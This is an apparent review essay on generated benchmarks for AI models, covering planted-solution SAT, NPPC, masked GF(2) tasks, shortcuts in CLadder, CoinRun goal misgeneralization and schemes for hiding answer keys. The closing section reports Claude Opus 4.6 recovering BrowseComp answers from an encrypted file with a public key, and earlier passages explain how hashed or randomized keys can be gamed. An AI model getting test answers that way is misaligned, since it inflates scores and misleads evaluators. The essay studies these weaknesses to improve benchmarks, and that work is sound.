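In experiments, the balanced formulas were about as hard as random ones with no hidden solution. Survey Propagation, then a leading solver, solved ordinary planted formulas with 10,000 variables at up to 5.6 clauses per variable, but failed on balanced ones at 4.25, where it also failed on random formulas. WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially on the balanced formulas. For formulas with *q* = 0.4, it could not feasibly solve 200-variable instances with more than about 5 clauses per variable.

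These results are for solvers that didn't know how the formulas were made. A developer who has read the generator's code can vote against the majority on a deceptive formula. The balanced formulas are safer, but with enough clauses, a solver can still exploit a pattern in pairs of literals. Two literals in the same clause both agree or both disagree with the hidden assignment only 38% of the time, compared with 50% in random clauses.

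Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, describe these constructions with a single model. A function *Q* sets the probability of each clause based on how many of its literals agree with the hidden assignment. They ask how many clauses a solver needs to find the assignment, or even to tell that there is one.

One choice of *Q* gives a variant called XOR-SAT, in which a clause is satisfied when an odd number of its literals are true. With three literals per clause, exactly half of all literals agree with the hidden assignment, and pairs of literals are balanced too. XOR-SAT is still easy, because each clause is a linear equation in 0s and 1s, and a computer can solve a thousand of them within seconds using the elimination method taught in school. Removing the statistical traces of a planted solution therefore doesn't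 make a problem hard if some other structure reveals the solution.

The model also covers a construction by Oded Goldreich that replaces these equations with rules that elimination can't solve. Goldreich proposed it as a one-way function, so at large sizes neither strong nor weak AI models would be able to solve it.

### Twenty-five NP-complete problems as an AI test

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, or NPPC, built an AI benchmark from 25 NP-complete problems, including 3-SAT, bin packing, graph coloring and the traveling salesman problem. They set four requirements for a benchmark that can keep up with better models:

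- It can produce ever harder problems.
- It can produce any number of new problems at each level of difficulty, so that models can't memorize them.
- A program can check answers efficiently at any difficulty.
- The problems cover a broad range of real applications.

NP-complete problems fit the third requirement well because their solutions are, by definition, quick to check. The generation process guarantees that every instance has at least one solution, and the checker accepts any valid one. The model has to produce a solution because it could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question.

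The first requirement is where NP-completeness was supposed to help. Yang and colleagues argue that problems with polynomial-time algorithms make poor tests because a model with a code interpreter can just run the algorithm, whereas tools can't fully solve NP-complete problems. That is true in the worst case, but the problems in the benchmark are much easier than the worst case:

- The ten levels of 3-SAT run from 5 variables and 5 clauses to 80 variables and 80 clauses. That is always one clause per variable, far below 4.27. A random formula with 80 of each has on average about 3 × 10¹⁹ solutions. Jia and colleagues cite a simple method that sets one variable after another without ever going back, and it has a constant chance of success on random formulas with up to 8/3 clauses per variable.
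- The hardest bandwidth problem asks for a suitable ordering of 8 points. There are only 40,320 orderings, and a program can try them all in well under a second.
- The hardest partition problem asks for a way to split 80 numbers, each at most 800, into two groups with equal sums. No sum can exceed 64,000, so a program can keep track of every reachable sum in about 5 million steps.

Evaluators could make all of these harder by changing the settings. For 3-SAT, they would need to raise the number of clauses per variable as well as the size. Yang and colleagues chose the levels for models working without tools, adjusting the range so that models solved over 90% of the problems at the first level and under 10% at the last.

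The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the results are now history. On 3-SAT the average scores were:

| Variables and clauses | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 30 | 97% | 53% | 36% | 9% |
| 50 | 83% | 28% | 14% | 1% |
| 60 | 64% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| 80 | 13% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Across the benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 led with 0.62, followed by o3-mini with 0.51 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.49. The scores separate the models clearly, but the decline on 3-SAT can't come from computational hardness, because formulas this sparse are easy. It more likely reflects how long a model can work through a list of constraints without losing track. Some of the decline also comes from the test conditions. The open model QwQ-32B, which was limited to 7,500 tokens, often ran out before it gave an answer.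 DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave up and guessed, or tried to adapt the solution of the worked example in the prompt.

An agent with a solver does much better on similar puzzles. Szeider gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a logic solver and let it correct its own programs. The model solved all 128 puzzles in *ASP-Bench*, and it solved the hard versions in all three runs. Szeider had kept the puzzles small enough for the solver to finish within 20 seconds, so the agent's job was to translate each puzzle into the solver's language.

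### A mask that the right information removes

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) comes closest to a problem that is solvable but has no shortcut. The paper uses GF(2), the arithmetic of 0 and 1 in which adding two bits, written ⊕, gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

The generator draws a sequence of secret terms *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on. In the main experiments each term is the product of 3 out of 12 data bits *v*, so it equals 1 only when all three bits are 1. Each term also has a switch bit *a*, and the output *y* is the sum of all the terms whose switches are on. The solver receives the first *g* terms and 32 rows, each showing the switches, the data bits and the output. It has to name the three bits in the next term. In every row the next term's switch is on, all later switches are off, and the earlier ones are random.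 The output is therefore

*y* = (*a*₁*M*₁(*v*) ⊕ … ⊕ *a*_g*M*_g(*v*)) ⊕ *M*_{g+1}(*v*).

The part in brackets is a mask that hides the value of the next term. A solver that has the earlier terms can calculate the mask and add it to *y*. This cancels the mask, because a bit added to itself gives 0.

A smaller version has 4 data bits and terms of 2 bits each. Suppose the known terms are *v*₁*v*₂ and *v*₂*v*₃, and the secret term is *v*₁*v*₄.

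1. In the first row both earlier switches are on, the data bits are 1, 1, 0, 1 and the output is 0. The known terms equal 1 and 0, so the mask is 1. Adding it to the output gives 1, so the secret term equals 1 and both its bits must be among bits 1, 2 and 4.
2. In the second row only the second switch is on, the data bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the output is 1. The mask is 0, so the secret term again equals 1 and both its bits must be among bits 1, 3 and 4.
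3. Only bits 1 and 4 are in both lists, so the secret term is *v*₁*v*₄.

Koplow and colleagues prove that this method takes polynomial time and that the number of rows it needs doesn't grow with *g*, which they call the depth. They also show that a solver using only the earlier terms can do no better than guess the next one, because the generator draws each term independently. With 220 ways to choose 3 bits out of 12, the guess is right 0.45% of the time.

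A solver that looks only at the rows can't calculate the mask. If *m* of the earlier switches are on, and a random term equals 1 with probability ρ, then a single output matches the secret term's value with a probability that differs from one half by just

½ |1 − 2ρ|ᵐ.

Koplow and colleagues fix the number of 1s among the data bits so that ρ is as close to one half as possible. With 12 data bits, the best choice is ten 1s, which makes ρ equal to 6/11 and |1 − 2ρ| equal to 1/11. The difference is 4.5 percentage points when one switch is on, and less than three in a hundred million when seven are on, which is typical at depth 15.

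Simple ciphers also add a random mask to a message, but here the question includes the key, so the test measures whether a model uses the key correctly.

Koplow and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the proof. It covers one row at a time, but all 32 rows share the same earlier terms, so a solver might learn something by comparing rows that it couldn't learn from any single row. They checked this with simulated solvers that had only part of the information. None of these could solve the task from depth 31 onward, although a cleverer method might still exist. The small number of rows matters because, with a few thousand rows from the same sequence of terms, a solver could write linear equations for the values of the unknown terms and solve them by elimination, as in XOR-SAT.

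Koplow and colleagues then tested two strong models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to run code. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts.

| Depth | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
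| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol 5.6's attempts with code at depth 255 ended in server errors. Counting them as failures lowers its score from 96% to 88%.

They attribute the drop without code to a failure to reason through unfamiliar problems as the number of steps grows. Simple slips could explain much of it. At depth 255, about half of the earlier switches are on in each row, so a model working by hand has to evaluate roughly 4,000 terms to remove the mask from all 32 rows. If it has a 99.9% chance of getting each term right, it gets all of them right less than 2% of the time. At depth 15 there are only about 240 terms, and the same accuracy gets them all right 79% of the time.

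Another experiment fits this explanation. Koplow and colleagues let two small Qwen models solve one step with code, then switched code execution off and gave them new rows for the next step. The models could still see the program that had just worked, and they had three chances to revise their answers, but they got at most 0.4% right, no better than guessing.

The masking therefore blocks the shortcuts it was designed to block, at least for the simulated solvers, but the skill that the score reflects depends on whether the model can use code. Without code, the test mostly measures whether a model can carry out thousands of small operations correctly. With code, it measures whether the model can write a short program to cancel the mask, which Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 did almost every time.

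## When models learn the generator instead of the skill

A fresh seed keeps a model from simply recalling answers, but all the problems come from the same program. If their answers follow a simple pattern, a model can learn it from practice problems and score well on new ones without the intended skill. Planted solutions can leave such a pattern in a problem's mathematics. Patterns can also come from the wording, the choice of numbers, or the cases the generator never produces. One test of causal reasoning has all of these patterns.

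### Comparing two numbers instead of reasoning about causes

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes a small imaginary world by stating which variables directly affect which others (the causal graph) and giving some probabilities. It then asks, for example, whether a treatment makes recovery more likely. CLadder computes the answer using the formal theory of causation.

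The graph matters because comparing rates can mislead. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases but only 20% of the mild ones. Treatment raises the recovery rate from 30% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Yet only 50% of treated patients recover, against 70% of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were severely ill. The treatment therefore looks harmful unless you know that severity affects both treatment and recovery, and correct for it.

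In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's own code to generate 9,866 new questions and found that many of them can be answered without causal reasoning. When a question asks about the average effect of a treatment, a solver can compare the first two probabilities in the text and check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". This rule is almost always right, even for questions that list seven probabilities. A very similar rule works for questions about the effect on people who received the treatment.

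Collider-bias questions, which concern two independent causes of a shared effect, are even easier. For instance, grades and sporting talent may be correlated among students at a selective college because either can get an applicant in, though neither affects the other. In CLadder, the answer is always no if the question asks whether one cause affects the other, and always yes if it asks whether one does *not* affect the other. The generator includes a correlation in the question but doesn't use it to determine the answer.

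Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. They gave it surface features, such as the length of the question, whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether phrases like "less likely" appeared. They didn't give it the causal graph. The random forest answered 87% of new questions correctly.

Language models can pick up the patterns too. Clarke and colleagues tested four open models that had probably never trained on CLadder, and they scored between 52% and 64% on the new questions. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 public CLadder examples, and above 94% after 16,000. The training rewarded only the final yes or no, without worked steps, and a model with 3 billion parameters improved at about the same rate as one with 32 billion. Clarke and colleagues argue that models of such different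 sizes would not improve at such similar rates if they were learning to reason about causes.

### Do the leading models use these shortcuts?

Clarke and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation for the leading models' high scores. CLadder published 41,748 example questions in 2023, and copies have spread across many public repositories, so later models could easily have trained on them. Scores have also risen steadily with model release date.

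Three experiments support their view. In one, they deleted the background statement, the causal graph, or both. Without the graph, most questions no longer have a definite answer, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

Another experiment tested questions with one word or number removed at a time, running each version 100 times. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy on one question from 100% to about 0%. On a nearly identical question with different variables, the model was right only 8% of the time before anything was removed.

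The third experiment used CounterBench, a separate set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with made-up words for variables. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) designed it so that models couldn't answer from general knowledge. Commercial models that did well on CLadder scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, where guessing gives 50%.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, at least for models that reason at length before answering. The forest's 87% proves that shortcuts exist, but not that any particular language model uses them. If the models did use them, they should do best on the question types where the forest does best. They don't, as Clarke and colleagues' own figures show:

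| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2% | 80.2% | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
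| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

A model that had learned CLadder's patterns would be unlikely to miss 30% of the collider questions, where one word settles the answer. On deterministic counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened under fixed logical rules, the forest found no usable pattern, yet both models got more than 93% right when they reasoned. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points. It should have helped less if GPT-5.5 had only recognized a familiar pattern.

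The deletion experiment has another explanation. Someone who reads that 70% of untreated and 50% of treated patients recovered, with no mention of severity, will naturally assume that the treatment does harm. Models may make the same assumption, which is usually right because CLadder rarely produces cases where the graph reverses the answer. The probabilities left in the question can also reveal parts of the graph. Some questions can be answered even without probabilities. A model that understands colliders doesn't need the numbers, and Clarke and colleagues note that knowing which story a question uses is often enough to predict the answer. A model might know the direction of an effect from CLadder's published data or from general knowledge.

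GPT-5.2 gave the fragile answers on a question type where it scores 74.9% without reasoning and 99.1% with reasoning. Clarke and colleagues don't report which setting they used, but an 8% baseline would be very odd for a model that is right 99% of the time, so the fragility probably affects immediate answers more than reasoned ones.

The CounterBench results are the most puzzling part of the evidence. The forest scored 79.1% there after training on CLadder, and the four fine-tuned models scored between 59% and 72%. So models that had certainly learned CLadder's patterns beat chance, while the leading models did not. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models must be relying on something other than the forest's features. The prompt may be one reason for their low scores, since it asked for a one-word answer. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt,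 75.8% when the prompt laid out the steps of causal analysis, and 89.4% when it also gave worked examples and told the model to turn each causal statement into a logical rule. With the plain prompt, several models gave the same answer to every question of a given type, which guarantees 50% because half of the correct answers are yes. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning seems very unlikely to lack an ability that the much older GPT-4o showed on the same questions.

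An earlier audit seems to contradict the finding that CLadder has shortcuts, probably because it used different features. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the answers to nineteen benchmarks from single words and word pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored above 0.2 on nine benchmarks, which means above 60% accuracy for balanced yes-or-no questions. Clarke and colleagues read the results as placing CLadder among the benchmarks least exposed to shortcuts, but their own forest would score about 0.74 on that scale if yes and no answers are equally common. A classifier that counts words treats "41%" and "76%" as unrelated words and has no information about which is larger, whereas Clarke and colleagues gave the forest that comparison as an input.

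A CLadder score of 87% is no evidence of causal reasoning, because the forest reaches it too. The 94% score on deterministic counterfactuals is better evidence, although a subtler pattern that the forest missed could explain some of it.

### More seeds, and a coin that never moved

Several years earlier, researchers had seen game-playing agents both memorize problems and learn patterns. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers commonly trained and tested agents on the same game levels, so an agent could do well by memorizing a route.

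Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with CoinRun, a simple platform game they built in which the player avoids obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far end of a level. A seed determines each level. They trained some agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and one agent on a new level every time, then tested them all on unseen levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent that always got new levels performed best, after training on about 2 million of them.

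The pattern held across other games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels, and trained agents on up to 100,000 levels of each. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between familiar and unseen levels. The researchers also trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels. These agents got through the first several levels and seemed to be learning the games, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the levels came in random order.

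More seeds prevented agents from memorizing levels, but they didn't determine what the agents learned instead. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward on every level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was moved at test time, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the relocated coin 59.13% of the time. A baseline agent collected it 55.50% of the time, so the trained agent probably got most of those coins only because they were on its path.

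Changing the generator worked, although adding seeds had not. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent pursue it wherever it appeared. With even this small variation, running to the end no longer always earned the reward.

### When the test is also the training material

Developers now use generators like these to train language models. A program creates a problem, the model attempts it, and another program checks the answer and assigns a reward. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators for this purpose, covering subjects including algebra, logic, graph problems and games. It claims that the method "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two problems are identical. CLadder shows why varied problems aren't enough.

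They also used the same generators as a test. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5%, for example, and Llama 4 Maverick 41.5%. A developer who trains its next model on Reasoning Gym is doing exactly what the library is for, and breaks no rule if the model then tops the ranking. How much such a score reveals about other abilities depends on what the training transfers to. Stojanovski and colleagues measured this by training copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on different groups of tasks:

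| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithmic tasks | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Algebra | Arithmetic | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Algebra | Abstract grid puzzles (ARC) | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | GSM8K, a set of school word problems | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | MATH, a set of competition problems | 48.5% | 58.2% |

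Some of these gains are large, but they are uneven. The half-point gain on GSM8K is smaller than the margin of error. On MATH, Qwen gained 9.7 points, while a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1 from similar training. The geometry result may partly reflect the model learning the answer format. Before training, it solved almost half of the MATH problems but under 1% of the geometry tasks, and Stojanovski and colleagues say models learn the format quickly in this kind of training.

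Training on more generators seems to help. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) built 400 generators and held out 50 for testing. Models did better on those 50 as the number of training generators increased, up to 256. Training on all 400 raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by only 0.49 points, with more than three times as much compute. In *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), three models trained on 520 generators of visual puzzles gained 2.5 to 3.1 points on average on outside benchmarks.

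Training on richer problems also transfers further. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained models to find which of several statements follows from a list of facts. The researchers tried to block shortcuts by giving every statement its own proof, then breaking one step in every proof except the right answer's, so that the wrong options looked almost as well supported as the right one. Models trained on simple if-then rules soon stopped improving on outside benchmarks. Models trained on problems that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all" kept improving, and gained up to 10.66 points on average across eight benchmarks.

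### Is mastering the generator the same as having the skill?

Some researchers see no problem with training on a test's generator. If a model can solve any Sudoku, it seems odd to object that it learned by solving a million of them. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues argue that an agent can master a Procgen game only by learning behavior that works across everything the generator varies. *BeyondBench* likewise counted gains from practice problems as real learning.

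Clarke and colleagues take the opposite view, suggesting that generated tests with public examples may be incompatible with evaluating powerful models, because a model that can't memorize the questions can still learn the generator's regularities. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from VSI-Bench, which asks questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how large the room is. Training a video model on 10,000 questions built from the same templates raised its score by 20.4 points. The same training raised its score by 18.8 points when it answered without seeing the videos, so most of the gain evidently came from learning which answers were likely. For example, the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2".

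Both sides can be right, because generators differ in whether some rule simpler than the intended skill gives the right answer to nearly every problem they produce. Such a rule exists for CoinRun and much of CLadder, but probably not for Sudoku, at least when the puzzles are large and varied. A model's score can't show whether it learned the rule or the skill, even on a million more problems from the same generator, because the two give the same answer to almost all of them. The evidence has to come from problems outside the generator, which is why the transfer results matter. The 50 held-out generators in *RLVE* are a better test than new seeds, although the same team wrote them and they may reflect the team's habits.

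The importance of practice also depends on what a reader wants to conclude from the score. If a company needs a model to sort lists, it doesn't matter whether the model practiced on a list generator. But many readers treat a benchmark score as a sign of general reasoning ability, and practice can raise scores on the practiced tasks far more than it improves performance elsewhere. For example, practice added 21 points to a small model's *BeyondBench* score, while Zeng and colleagues' model gained only 3.37 points on outside benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and methods.

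In the five-type taxonomy of contamination, Angulo and colleagues list "regeneration from a published generator" among the remedies for distributional contamination, the type at issue here. They recommend scoring a model on both the original and the altered or regenerated questions. If the scores differ by no more than chance would produce, they treat the result as no evidence of this type of contamination.

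CLadder passes that check even though models can learn its generator's patterns. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on their new questions and between 94.1% and 95.2% on the four original sets, with no significant difference. The fine-tuned open models would also have passed. After training on the published examples, they scored above 94% on the regenerated questions, but they had learned at least some of the generator's patterns. Regenerating the questions changes the numbers and stories but keeps the patterns, so the check detects models that memorized the old questions but not models that learned the patterns. The other changes that Angulo and colleagues suggest, such as altering numbers or adding irrelevant clauses, help only if they break the pattern. Changing the two probabilities in a CLadder question doesn't break it, because the model can compare the new ones in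 the same way.

### How a test maker can look for shortcuts

The simplest precaution is for designers to try to cheat on a test before releasing it. Brown and colleagues recommend training a model on the test itself while withholding the information the test is supposed to require. They split the questions into five parts, train on four, predict the answers to the fifth, and repeat for each part. On VSI-Bench, a text-only model scored 24.7% before this training and 42.7% after. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions that don't follow templates, training made almost no difference. The procedure took 36 minutes on a single graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, and a random forest trains in seconds.

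The procedure also scores each question by how easily the model guessed it, so the designer knows which ones to rewrite or drop. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench using hand-written filters for the patterns they had found. The trained video model's score without the videos fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, while its score with them fell only from 57.1% to 48.7%. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap between the two scores unchanged on average. However, the filtered benchmark is a different test, because the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

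The two audits of CLadder show that the choice of features matters a great deal. A designer with the generator's code can read it for likely patterns and add features that express them, such as comparisons between numbers. Designers should break down results by question type, since an average can hide a type where the shortcut always works. Clarke and colleagues also recommend publishing the simple model's score next to the language models' scores, so that readers can see that 87% on CLadder is unremarkable.

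An evaluator can check whether a language model uses a shortcut by comparing its accuracy on the questions that the simple model got right with its accuracy on the rest. Pacchiardi and colleagues did this for 44 language models and found moderate evidence that those from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the questions the simple model got right. Those questions might just be easier, so the comparison alone can't prove that a model uses a shortcut. Clarke and colleagues could have made the same comparison on CLadder's individual questions, which would have tested their explanation more directly than the forest's overall score did.

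Another useful check is to delete essential information, such as the graph in a graph problem, but the evaluator has to work out what score is still possible without it. If the only options are yes and no, the model has to guess, and a sensible guess may be right more than half the time. Adding a third option, "cannot be determined", would show whether the model detects that something is missing. If it still answers yes or no without the graph, it probably wasn't using the graph before.

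Varying the generator does more than any of these checks, because it can separate the shortcut from the skill. For CLadder, the test maker would produce many questions like the one about severely ill patients, where comparing two rates gives the wrong answer. For CoinRun, the test maker would move the coin. The test maker can also write several generators for the same skill, publish some for practice, and keep the others private. Clarke and colleagues similarly suggest withholding the generator and all its output, and they note that some causal inference competitions have done so with some success. Keeping only the seed secret would still let developers practice on the generator.

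## Publishing a test while hiding its answers

If a test maker withholds the generator and every problem, outsiders can't check whether the questions are sound or run a new model on them, so they have to take the scores on trust. Many test makers would rather publish a test that lets anyone grade answers without revealing the correct ones. Hiding the answers matters most when experts wrote the questions by hand, because a generator can't replace those questions from a new seed after a leak.

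| Method | What the public receives | What a reader must do to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed answers | The questions and a fingerprint of each answer | Guess until a fingerprint matches |
| Randomized answers | The questions and one of several acceptable answers to each | Memorize the published choices |
| Encrypted answers | The questions, the scrambled answers and often the key | Find the key |
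| Internal model states | The answers in plain text, and the questions as numbers from inside a model | Turn the numbers back into text, or train on them directly |

If the questions are readable, a developer can also work out the answers by ordinary means, such as hiring experts. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer may even collect test questions from the web and have them labeled without knowing that they belong to a test.

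### Hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to test models on subjects such as bioterrorism and cyberwarfare, where a published answer key would be dangerous. The scheme borrows from how websites store passwords. A website keeps only a hash of each password, the same kind of fingerprint that commitments use. At login, it hashes what the user typed and compares the two hashes.

1. Each expert writes questions with answers, then hashes every answer together with its question.
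2. An auditor collects the questions and hashes, and sends the questions alone to the other experts.
3. Those experts answer the questions they are sure about and hash their answers in the same way.
4. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which the hashes disagree, and publishes the rest.

The auditor never sees an answer. To grade a model, anyone can hash its reply together with the question and check for a match.

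Cryptographers call the added question text a salt. Because the salt gives the same chemical name a different hash for each question, an attacker can't hash a million names once and look up every answer in the resulting list. They have to hash the names again for each question.

A salt doesn't help when a question has few plausible answers, since anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which matches. Bricman therefore uses a deliberately slow hash function. In one example setting, each hash takes about a minute on one processor core. The table shows the maximum time needed to find one answer on one core.

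| Plausible answers | One second per guess | One minute per guess |
|---|---|---|
| 4 options | 4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 (a whole number below 1,000) | 17 minutes | 17 hours |
| 1 million (a long list of names) | 12 days | 1.9 years |
| 1 trillion | 32,000 years | 1.9 million years |

An attacker with a thousand cores can divide these times by a thousand. Making the hash slower doesn't help much, because it slows honest graders too. The attacker's work per question is always the grader's work multiplied by the number of plausible answers. Lengthening a secret seed, by contrast, takes the test maker almost no extra work.

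An attacker can also use a language model to rank the candidate answers and try the likeliest first, as Bricman discusses. Suppose a model gets 30% of a 1,000-question test right on its first try, but its first 100 guesses include the right answer for 60% of the questions. Checking all those guesses takes at most 100,000 hashes, or about 28 hours on one core at one second per hash. The developer then knows which guesses were right and can train the model on them, which could raise its first-try score to 60%. An agent with the hashes and a code interpreter could check its guesses the same way during the test.

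Bricman replies that a model able to find an answer in a few guesses already has part of the knowledge. This reply is reasonable when the aim is to keep dangerous facts from people who lack them, but it doesn't help a reader who takes the score as a measure of what the model gets right on its first try.

Bricman also expected all-or-nothing grading to make hashed answers hard to train against, because a near miss gets no credit. This argument is much weaker now that developers routinely train reasoning models on right-or-wrong rewards. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that the answers in FrontierMath, a set of mostly private mathematics problems, suit reinforcement learning because a program can grade them.

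Hashing several answers together would make guessing harder. Bricman suggests a similar method for hiding later questions, in which all the answers from one stage of a test combine to form the key to the next. Ten four-option answers hashed as one string have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. Trying them all at one second per guess would take 12 days, compared with 40 seconds if each answer were hashed separately. But a model that answers 90% of questions correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time, and the grader couldn't distinguish a model with nine right answers from one with none.

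Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are written differently from the expert's. Changing a single character changes the whole hash, so "acetylsalicylic acid" fails if the expert wrote "aspirin". Bricman recommends asking for a standard notation such as SMILES, which represents a molecule as a line of text. Even SMILES allows both CCO and OCC for ethanol, so the question would need a rule for choosing between them. The scheme works best for answers like a 20-digit whole number, which has one spelling and too many possible values to try, and it can't grade proofs or essays.

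### Randomized answers

In *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?*, Ishida and colleagues (2025) make each published answer partly random. The test maker rewrites each question so that it has several correct answers, picks one at random and publishes only that one.

A test maker can hide the answer to "What is 17 × 6?" by telling the solver to work out the product and then add either 1 or 2, chosen at random. Both 103 and 104 are then correct. The test maker flips a coin to choose between them and publishes 103. A reader can't tell from 103 alone whether the product is 102 or 101. A model that multiplies perfectly will match the published answer half the time, because that answer depends on a coin flip.

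On 1,000 such questions, a perfect model that has not seen the published choices scores about 50%. It has roughly a one in twenty chance of scoring above 52.6%, and less than a one in a thousand chance of scoring above 55%. A score of 60% is therefore very strong evidence that the model was exposed to the published choices. In experiments by Ishida and colleagues, the check detected contamination across many benchmarks, models and training methods.

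Unlike the other protections, this ceiling doesn't depend on any unproved hardness assumption if the coin flips are truly random, because no amount of computing power helps predict them.

The check is much less sensitive for weaker models. If a model can solve a fraction *s* of the questions, its honest score is *s*/2. If it has also memorized the published answers to a fraction *f* of them, chosen at random, its expected score is

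*f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*/2,

which exceeds 50% only when *f* is greater than (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*). A model that can solve 90% of the questions crosses the line after memorizing about 9% of the key. One that can solve 60% has to memorize 29%, and one that can solve nothing has to memorize half. So the models with the most to gain from a leak can hide the most of it. A developer who knows about the ceiling could also stop just short of it, and a weak model would then look like a perfect one.

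The coin flips also make scores less precise. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a model that solves 90% of the questions from one that solves 95%, and asks each question once. The gap between their scores shrinks from 5 points to 2.5 while the noise grows, so the evaluator needs about 14 times as many questions. Allowing more correct answers per question hides the true answer better but makes scores even less precise, and with ten correct answers per question, a perfect model scores 10%.

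### Encrypted answers and published keys

In 2023, Jacovi and colleagues proposed the simplest method, which is to encrypt the test files and post the key next to them. What they call a "public key" is an ordinary password that everyone can read, unlike the public-key cryptography that secures websites. A password-protected zip archive is enough, but it needs the password because some web crawlers automatically unpack compressed files.

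They wanted to keep test questions out of the training data that crawlers collect from billions of pages. They assume that developers want clean tests and won't try to cheat, and they leave protection against cheats to other researchers. The method is sensible for that purpose and takes little effort. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice for benchmarks, recommends either this method or a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find test files in their training data and remove them.

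The assumption about honest developers doesn't cover a model that can search the web and run code. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online, encrypted its answers, but the key was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the answers while working on two of the problems. A review flagged 11 unintended solutions, and the model got 8 of those problems right again with the leaks removed. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the model's score in its *System Card* (2026) from 86.81% to 86.57%.

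The key was published, so the model didn't have to break any encryption, despite what the headline suggests. Encrypting answers with a published key hides them from programs that don't look for the key, but not from a reader that can look for it. The correction was only a quarter of a point because this model rarely tried to get the answers, not because they were well protected.

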